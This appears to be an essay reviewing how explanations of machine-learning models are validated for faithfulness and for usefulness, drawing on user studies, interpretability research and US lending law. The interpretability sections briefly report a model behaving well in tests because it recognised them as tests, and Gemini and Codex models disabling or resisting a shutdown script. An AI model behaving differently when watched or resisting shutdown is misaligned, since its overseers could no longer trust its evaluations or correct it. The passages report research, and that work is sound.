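An ideal officer, who knows exactly how the data relate to repayment, gains nothing from the explanation, because $Z$ adds no information about repayment beyond $X$ and $\hat{Y}$. An explanation can therefore improve these decisions only by helping a real officer use the available information better, and a true explanation may not do that. An explanation can still add information about the model itself, since one applicant's data and score do not reveal how the model works.

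Readers can also fail to use a short explanation. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model acted as an auditor and had to judge whether a classifier's training data included toxic comments. It saw the classifier's most important sparse-autoencoder features. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but showing them to the auditor raised its accuracy by only 0.02, and showing it five raised accuracy by 0.04. Both gains were well below what the information allowed.

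To be useful, an explanation must be relevant to the task, short enough to take in, and given in time, and the user must be able to act on it. The bank's network may use 16-bit numbers, but knowing this doesn't help Ana. A correct reason comes too late if she has already taken a costlier loan elsewhere. And a loan officer without the authority to overrule the model cannot make better decisions, however good the explanation is.

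### When the explanation is the model

To show that a faithful explanation can fail, researchers need one whose faithfulness is not in doubt. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear regression that predicts apartment prices in New York. The model starts from a constant and adds a fixed amount, called a coefficient, for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The constant and coefficients fully define the model, so anyone who sees them has a faithful explanation.

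In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the model's help. Some saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and both versions gave nearly the same predictions.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients best predicted its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although everyone would have done better on typical apartments by copying their model's predictions.

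The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000, far too much. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US median. The explanation was faithful and had passed a test of simulatability, but it did not help people catch the model's error.

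Even eight coefficients may be too many. People who saw all eight predicted the model's output less accurately than any other group, including people who saw none. They also made the least accurate price estimates. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.

They suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting it. This might be because they had already noticed the layout, or because they could see their first estimate when they gave their final answer. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the first possibility by adding an on-screen warning about unusual apartments. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no warning,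 but there was no significant difference when there was one.

The coefficients helped the researchers design apartments that the model would misprice. The researchers were looking for the model's weaknesses, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. The experiments show that faithfulness is not enough to make an explanation work, but they involved lay people and one simple kind of model, so they don't show that experts would make the same mistakes.

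### Explanations that are part of the computation

A more complex model can also have explanations built in. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested one that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The model bases its estimate on similarities between parts of the image and parts of its training images, and shows the clinician the matching parts as the explanation.

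These comparisons contribute to the estimate, which is a good reason to expect the explanation to be faithful. But the screen shows only four of them, which account for about 80% of the model's reasoning on average. The researchers also did not test whether clinicians see the same similarity that the model computes, and one participant complained that the marked areas often had no relation to the test image. The study therefore establishes faithfulness only in part.

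Nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics each estimated fetal age from 65 images at each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with the estimate and its explanation. The last improvement could easily be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. They normally work out a fetus's age from measurements and had no training in judging it by eye.

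When the explanations were added, six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. One of the four wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That person's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%. Because the model was more accurate than the clinicians, ignoring it reduced accuracy.

*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), a thesis that includes the same study, concludes that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they do not match how users make decisions. The published averages do not establish a reduction in either. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which is also within the range of chance. Some participants performed worse, but everyone went through the stages once and in the same order, so practice and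 ordinary variation may explain part of the changes. Two participants' average errors changed by 1.1 and 0.4 days even though both agreed with the model on every image at both of the later stages.

### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

If faithfulness were enough to make explanations useful, the methods with the best faithfulness scores should help people most. Colin and colleagues tested this with six heatmap methods and 1,150 people. Participants studied images with a network's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps, so a heatmap could not simply give the answer away. The usefulness of a method after $K$ training images is

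$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with heatmaps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without heatmaps})}$$

A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. The table gives the overall scores for three of the methods and for a control, which marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the network.

| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves from two plant families | Two species of fox |
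|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first network used the background to tell wolves from huskies, and Grad-CAM helped people notice this. None of the six methods helped with the foxes, which the network often confused. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods for the wolves but among the most useful for the leaves.

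Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the network's score fell. Methods that did better on this test were not more useful. If anything, they were less useful, and some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. But the study compared only six methods per task, and networks can react to deleted pixels simply because the altered image is unfamiliar. The experiment shows that one popular faithfulness score is a poor guide to usefulness, but not how useful a heatmap would be if researchers knew it was faithful.

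The researchers suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. A heatmap might correctly mark the ears of both species without showing which ear shape the network associates with each. Their data fit this idea, since the heatmaps helped least where the marked regions of the two classes looked most alike.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) also compared automatic scores with usefulness, but its scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box that a person drew around the object, not how faithful the heatmap is. As *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a network may rely on something other than the object, and a heatmap that marks the object will then look right but be wrong. The correlations between the scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. This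 is evidence that a plausible heatmap may not help people, but it leaves open whether a faithful one would.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had labelled images correctly. Some saw heatmaps from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small part of an image that keeps the classifier's confidence highest, which is close to optimizing for sufficiency. On dog breeds, people with these heatmaps were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.7% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. A method designed to do well on something like a faithfulness test had made people less accurate, though Nguyen and colleagues did not check how faithful its heatmaps were. Most of the participants probably knew too little about dog breeds to use a heatmap that marked a large part of the dog's body.

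### Fraud analysts at work

An explanation that has not been checked for faithfulness may fail to help people because it is unfaithful, so its failure is not evidence that faithful explanations fail. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most realistic experiments, but this problem limits what we can learn from it. The experiment tested whether explanations improved people's work, but not whether the explanations were faithful.

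The participants were three professional analysts who reviewed transactions from a large online merchant. A model gives each transaction a risk score, and the analysts mostly review those with middling scores. In 2021, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues tested three explanation methods with the same analysts and reported that explanations improved accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues retested the methods but made the task more like the analysts' real work.

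| | 2021 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Main measure of good decisions | Accuracy and related measures | Revenue lost through mistakes |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features, or irrelevant details such as the seconds in a timestamp |
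| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

The change of measure matters because some mistakes cost more than others. The researchers estimated that approving a fraudulent sale costs the merchant three times its value, while blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value. Suppose an explanation leads analysts to block ten fewer legitimate sales of $100 but to miss three more frauds of $100. They make seven fewer mistakes, but the merchant saves $800 on the legitimate sales and loses $900 to the frauds, a net loss of $100.

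| Analysts saw the transaction and | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| the risk score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| the score and a TreeSHAP explanation | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| the score and a TreeInterpreter explanation | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| the score and a LIME explanation | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| the score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
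| the score and irrelevant details | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

No explanation significantly improved accuracy or reduced losses compared with the score alone. Analysts using LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest losses, though these differences may be due to chance. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per decision. Even so, the analysts were more confident with real explanations than with the score alone.

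Several parts of the design changed at once, so nobody can tell which change removed the earlier benefit. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition included only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The analysts also saw the explanations in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last, and may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations before they reached the placebos. The results are a good reason for the merchant not to use these tools as they are, but they don't show whether the tools failed because they were unfaithful.

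The analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and for an interface that directed them to the relevant information. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment that supports this request. In a simplified version of matching research papers to reviewers, most participants thought that standard explanations helped, but their decisions got worse. Their decisions improved when the software instead highlighted similar passages in the two documents. These highlights showed people what they needed for the task without explaining the model. A faithful explanation of the model may not give people that information.

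### Trials and meta-analyses since 2025

Recent medical evidence also suggests that most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heatmap. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was statistically significant. The review rated just eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

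*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. A later version (2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations, using data from 7,706 participants, and found that explanations improved performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. We can learn little about faithful explanations from the average gain unless the original experiments checked faithfulness.

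Explanations can also bring real benefits in some settings even when their average effect is small. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that domain experts did better with heatmaps than with the same kind of help from a black-box AI. People may need practice to use explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found only ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. The fraud analysts said the lack of such feedback was an important difference between the experiment and their normal work. Short experiments may therefore underestimate explanations that people could learn to use.

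A faithful explanation may also fail because it comes when the user doesn't want one. In interviews for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians who treat HIV felt they needed an explanation mainly when the AI disagreed with their own judgment. If other professionals feel the same way, software that explains every case will often take up their time with explanations they don't want. The interviews did not test whether explanations on request lead to better decisions.

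### Is the presentation to blame?

One objection is that these failures come from the presentation rather than the explanation. The apartment experiments support this, since a warning on the screen removed the harm without changing the coefficients. The objection could also apply to the ultrasound study, where none of the clinicians had used heatmaps to analyze images before. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that training, or a format closer to how clinicians normally reason, might give better results.

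Users always see an explanation in some format, alongside some amount of other information. If people make worse decisions with the model's eight coefficients on their screen, that explanation has failed for them, even if the same numbers would have worked in a better design.

The objection still helps a developer decide what to fix. Testing the same content in two formats shows whether the format is at fault. In the apartment experiment, people who saw the coefficients with the warning did as well as people who did not see the coefficients, so the format explained the harm. But the coefficients still gave them no advantage in correcting the model, and a better format may not have given them one. Redesigning the fox heatmaps would not help either if people needed to know the shape of the ears, because the heatmaps never contained that information.

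Presenting an explanation differently can also change whether it is true. The fraud software showed only the six features with the highest scores, and the ultrasound software left out about a fifth of the model's reasoning. Ana's letter had room for one reason, so the software wrote "refused because of debt" even though another feature had an equal score. The bank therefore has to check the faithfulness of both the scores and the letter Ana reads.

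## Whether either check can be dropped

Running both checks takes more work than running one, and some researchers think one is enough. Others would keep the faithfulness check but accept a rough match between the explanation and the model.

### Judging explanations by results

The recent case for putting usefulness first grew out of disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Researchers had mostly compared autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a network's activations with only a few features active, but it was unclear what a given reconstruction error meant for anything else. If the features really were the concepts a model uses, they should have helped with some practical task.

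Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried this in 2025 on the task of detecting harmful requests to a chat model. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. Because it can use all of them, it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers hoped that a probe limited to a few autoencoder features would pick up only the relevant concepts and so do better on unfamiliar data. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, which included new ways of disguising harmful requests.

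The ordinary probe was nearly perfect on the new data. A probe with a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new data. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Using the features, the researchers noticed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as brackets at the end, and removed them, which may also have helped the ordinary probe.

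Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options helps someone who tries several kinds of probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, this person would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes brought no meaningful gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. In direct comparisons, they did not beat ordinary probes when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the kind of text changed.

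These tasks all came with labelled examples, and ordinary statistics already works well on them, so the results leave open whether autoencoders help people discover things nobody has thought to label. Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for exploring mysterious failures, though they cut back their own research on them. The post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that accuracy at reproducing activations may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

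In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a more general lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They argued that researchers should choose an important goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests, and measure progress on a proxy task, a stand-in for the goal that can be measured on today's models. They also recommended trying the simplest methods first. They would judge even attempts to reverse-engineer a whole network by their results on such tasks.

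The main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior in the existing tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. The researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and the researchers succeeded with only a partial understanding of the model.

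But the 8% is hard to interpret without a faithfulness check. If the direction also represented something related to misbehavior, subtracting the direction could have caused the bad behavior instead of revealing it. The team does not think this happened, but it describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

Sam Marks's *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025) argues for usefulness on different grounds, treating success on a task as evidence that an insight is real. Marks worries that an insight may be an illusion, like the heatmaps that looked just as good for a random network, or true but trivial. Both are less likely if the insight lets researchers do something that the best other methods cannot. The task must make sense without reference to interpretability, so "make this model more honest" qualifies but "find the circuit for this behavior" does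 not.

Marks also gives an example of how hard it is to find the best alternative method. Marks and colleagues had built SHIFT, a tool for training a classifier to infer people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender. SHIFT finds and removes internal features that seem related to gender. It did well against the only reasonable alternative they could think of, but Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies works about as well. Until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails, SHIFT's success is weak evidence that it depends on any insight into the model.

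### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

The main objection to relying on proxy tasks is that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it (Goodhart's law). Google DeepMind raises this problem itself, with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Suppose 95 of the 100 lies in a test set come with an admission, so the detector catches 95%. If a later model makes such admissions for only 5 lies in 100, the detector will catch 5%. Its developers could have found this weakness earlier by deleting the admissions from the test set and running the detector again, which is a simple faithfulness check on the claim that the detector responds to lying.

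A solution can also fail to carry over without any over-optimization. The same team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, which is good evidence that confusion explained its behavior. But other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarification.

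The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace it when it does. This is harder when the goal concerns hidden motives. In a follow-up post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that standard machine learning is the better choice for problems that people can easily detect from a model's behavior. If so, interpretability matters most for problems that are hard to detect from behavior, where researchers have few known answers to build a proxy task from. They can plant a motive and look for it, but Karvonen and colleagues found that tools that find planted quirks may not explain natural behavior.

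In practice, the team's proposal keeps much of faithfulness validation, because it allows a proxy task to be a prediction about the model itself. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful ones. Checking this prediction tests a claim about mechanism. The remaining disagreement is over whether an accurate account of a model counts as progress before anyone has found a use for it.

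### The case for full understanding

In the post *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao compares testing a model's behavior to debugging a program with print statements. Each printed message gives a little information, and the programmer may piece together a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's internal state and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

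Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on future models, which will probably differ greatly from current ones. For example, someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it runs can't predict when it will break again.

Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback, but would get it from faithfulness tests. One such test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations of its features, and checks whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and make them stricter as their methods improve.

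There has been some progress by this standard. The 2022 circuit for choosing between "John" and "Mary" contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test is also somewhat stricter because it replaces everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of text. The earlier test used averages over prompts for the same task, which keep whatever those prompts have in common.

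However, the new circuits come from networks that the researchers trained to be readable, with most of their weights set to zero. Gao accepts that this makes the comparison harder. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that it is still difficult to keep such networks readable when scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It also gives preliminary results on using the method to explain existing networks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the work as "a very ambitious bet".

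A commenter on Gao's post objects that full understanding is unattainable because no person can take in all the detail of a large model. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter doubts that it differs from the pragmatic approach. This is a good objection to making complete understanding the standard, but not to checking whether a particular claim about a model is true.

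### Using only models that people can read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. An explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it. A simpler explanation will be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model for 90% of defendants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a judge may not know which group a defendant belongs to.

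Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. On tables of data with meaningful columns, they often do about as well as black boxes. For example, a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used.

Oh (2024) disagrees with Rudin in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* but cites theoretical results that support Rudin's concern. Some show that for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful is computationally intractable. Another shows that popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves.

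A readable model makes faithfulness much easier to check, but it may still not help its users, as the apartment experiments showed. Rudin's proposal therefore does not remove the need for an operational test. The proposal is also less helpful for tasks such as recognizing images or translating text, where neural networks tend to be much more accurate than readable models.

Readable parts can be useful when experts can correct them. Lee and colleagues describe models that first identify concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of disease in an X-ray, and then base their output on them. In one study of knee arthritis, predictions improved significantly when experts corrected the model's concepts. But experts have to choose and label the concepts, which often do not transfer to other tasks or even other datasets.

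### Accepting an approximation

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher defended post-hoc explanations against the objection that they are mere rationalizations. The objection is that a method such as LIME builds a simple model that computes its answers differently from the original and sometimes gives different ones. Fleisher replies that scientific models also misrepresent what they describe. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. If explanations work the same way, they can provide understanding without matching the model's outputs perfectly or copying its steps.

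Oh defends a similar view for scientific research, where people often care less about the model than about the phenomenon it predicts. Let $f$ be the true outcome, $h$ the model's prediction and $p$ the prediction of a simple rule offered as an explanation. For yes-or-no outcomes,

$$P(p \neq f) \le P(h \neq f) + P(p \neq h)$$

For example, if a model is wrong for 10% of patients and the rule disagrees with the model for 5%, the rule is wrong for at most 15%. A researcher could learn from such a rule even though it does not describe the model exactly.

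Oh requires researchers to acknowledge the limits of explanations and test the resulting hypotheses against evidence. The argument covers predictive models for science, not generative models such as chatbots. Oh also points to evidence that methods designed for a particular question can be far more reliable than general-purpose attributions.

Philosophers are still discussing the comparison with idealized models, for example in Knoks and Raleigh's *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (2025). One reason to doubt the comparison is that physicists know which assumptions of the ideal gas law are false and when this matters, such as at high pressure. People who read a LIME explanation usually don't know this about the explanation, so they need a faithfulness check to find out where it fails.

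A low error rate is not enough either, because the errors may conceal what the user wants to know. The most persuasive rules in the bail study concealed the model's use of race. An approximation may predict the model's outputs well but be useless for finding out whether the model discriminates. Accepting approximations lowers the standard for faithfulness, but someone still has to decide which errors matter for the intended use and measure them.

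### Refusal notices under US law

US lenders face this choice whenever they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to tell the applicant the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to show how law and purpose can guide the choice of a faithfulness test.

The official interpretation of Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason. But it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and the interpretation doesn't require any particular method for selecting reasons.

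The notices have two purposes. One is to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. This requires faithfulness, since a lender could otherwise refuse someone because of race and cite an innocent reason. The other is to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their applications or correct errors in their records, and a true reason may not be enough for that.

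The parts of the statute and the official interpretation that require accurate reasons have not changed, although related rules and guidance have. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, stated that this requirement applies fully to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much other guidance. In April 2026 it published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its effects, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

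Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, and the company later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors, using the Shapley method.
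4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The score is the log-odds of default, $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure ranks notices of a fixed length exactly as one faithfulness test does. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when the group contains more of the factors listed in it.

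They support using a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because the lender has to explain in the notice why it refused the applicant instead of approving them. The procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favorable 75th percentile on every input, which may be far better than an applicant needs for approval.

Interactions between factors are harder to handle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

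| Factor | Share under the procedure | Fall in score if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score more than correcting either of these. If the applicant needs to lower the score by 6, correcting both named factors would lower it by only 5.5, while correcting missed payments and high use of credit would lower it by 7. And if the lender has the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

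The lender cannot solve the problem by always naming the factors that would help most if each were corrected alone. That rule would give both of Ana's problems a value of 0, the same as an input the model ignores. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law leaves open how to rank factors that interact, and that a lender has to justify its choice.

Ana's letter gives only her debt as a reason, although her late payment contributed equally. If both count as principal reasons, omitting one breaks the rule. A letter that named both would be accurate, but it would not have to state that either was enough on its own, so Ana might still fix only one. The accuracy requirement protects her from false reasons but does not guarantee all the information she needs.

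### Which uses need which check

The right combination of checks depends on what people will do with the explanation.

| Use | Operational validation | Faithfulness validation | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | Needed: do developers fix the fault better or faster with the explanation, without causing new faults? | Needed: to behavior if they will change the training data, and to mechanism if they will edit the model's internal parts | An edit can work in the wrong place, and a true explanation can be too long to help |
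| Advice to a refused applicant | Needed: do more applicants later get a loan? | Needed, to behavior: would the suggested changes alter the decision? | The applicant has to understand and follow the advice, but the order of the model's steps doesn't matter |
| Safety audit | Needed for the tool, on models with planted faults | Needed, to mechanism, for any claim about hidden motives or reasoning | A model may behave well in tests for the wrong reasons, and real cases have no known answer |
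| Scientific hypothesis | Needed in a broad sense: does the explanation lead to hypotheses that survive new experiments? | Needed if the researcher claims the model found the pattern, but an approximation with known errors may do | The hypothesis is about the world, so experiments have to settle it |

Faithfulness validation is unnecessary if people only want a good result, can measure it under the conditions of actual use, and draw no conclusions about the model. The clerk who predicts refusals from overdrafts meets these conditions as long as the bank keeps checking the predictions. A scientist may also get a good idea from a false explanation and confirm it by experiment.

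Operational validation is unnecessary if the aim is only to establish a fact about the model. An investigator who wants to know whether a lending model used race needs a true answer, whether or not it improves anyone's performance. But if the investigator then gives officials a report to help them regulate lenders, whether the report helps them is a separate question.

### Running both checks on the same explanation

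Lee and colleagues propose three standards for claims about how a model works. The claims should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove them wrong. They should be reproducible, with the same result across repeated runs and small changes. They should also predict behavior nobody has yet observed. All three standards can guide the faithfulness check, and an operational test can follow it.

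Suppose Ana's bank wants to tell applicants: "High debt or a late payment in the last year is enough for refusal. You have both, so you need to resolve both." It could test this as follows:

1. **State what would prove it wrong.** One counterexample would be an applicant with high debts and no late payments whose refusal probability is 0.1. Another would be an applicant like Ana who resolves only one problem and whose probability then falls to 0.1.
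2. **Repeat the explanation.** The bank runs the software again, with the inputs in a different order and with small changes to the application that should not matter. If the stated reasons change, it finds out why before going on.
3. **Predict new cases.** The bank writes down the expected outputs for applications it has not yet run, and then runs them. It includes cases that separate the explanation from its closest rivals, such as high debts with no overdraft.
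4. **Check the final wording.** If someone shortens the text to fit the letter, the bank repeats the faithfulness tests on the new version.
5. **Test it on people.** The bank randomly assigns volunteers to play refused applicants. Some see only the refusal, some see reasons copied from another application, some see general advice on getting a loan, and some see the explanation. Each volunteer chooses what to change, and the bank runs the model on the revised application.

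The bank should test faithfulness first, because that test needs only the model and lets the bank reject false explanations before anyone receives them. The volunteers' choices give a quick measure of usefulness, without a wait of months for a new decision. But choosing to pay off a debt in an experiment is easier than paying it off, so the bank should later compare real applicants who receive different but accurate letters.

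For a claim about the model's internal steps, the third step has to include interventions inside the model. Lee and colleagues point out that many current claims would be hard to support this way, because changing a feature often affects several behaviors at once, or has the expected effect on one input but not on a similar one. A researcher should therefore state in advance which behavior the intervention will change, which will stay the same, and on what range of inputs.

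The bank can also use the two results to decide what to do next. If the explanation is faithful but does not help the volunteers, the bank can reword it or add missing information, and then repeat both checks. If it helps but fails the faithfulness check, the bank should not send it as the reason for a refusal. The bank can still find out which part helped. If that was the advice to pay bills on time, the bank can offer it as general advice, with no claim about how the model decided.
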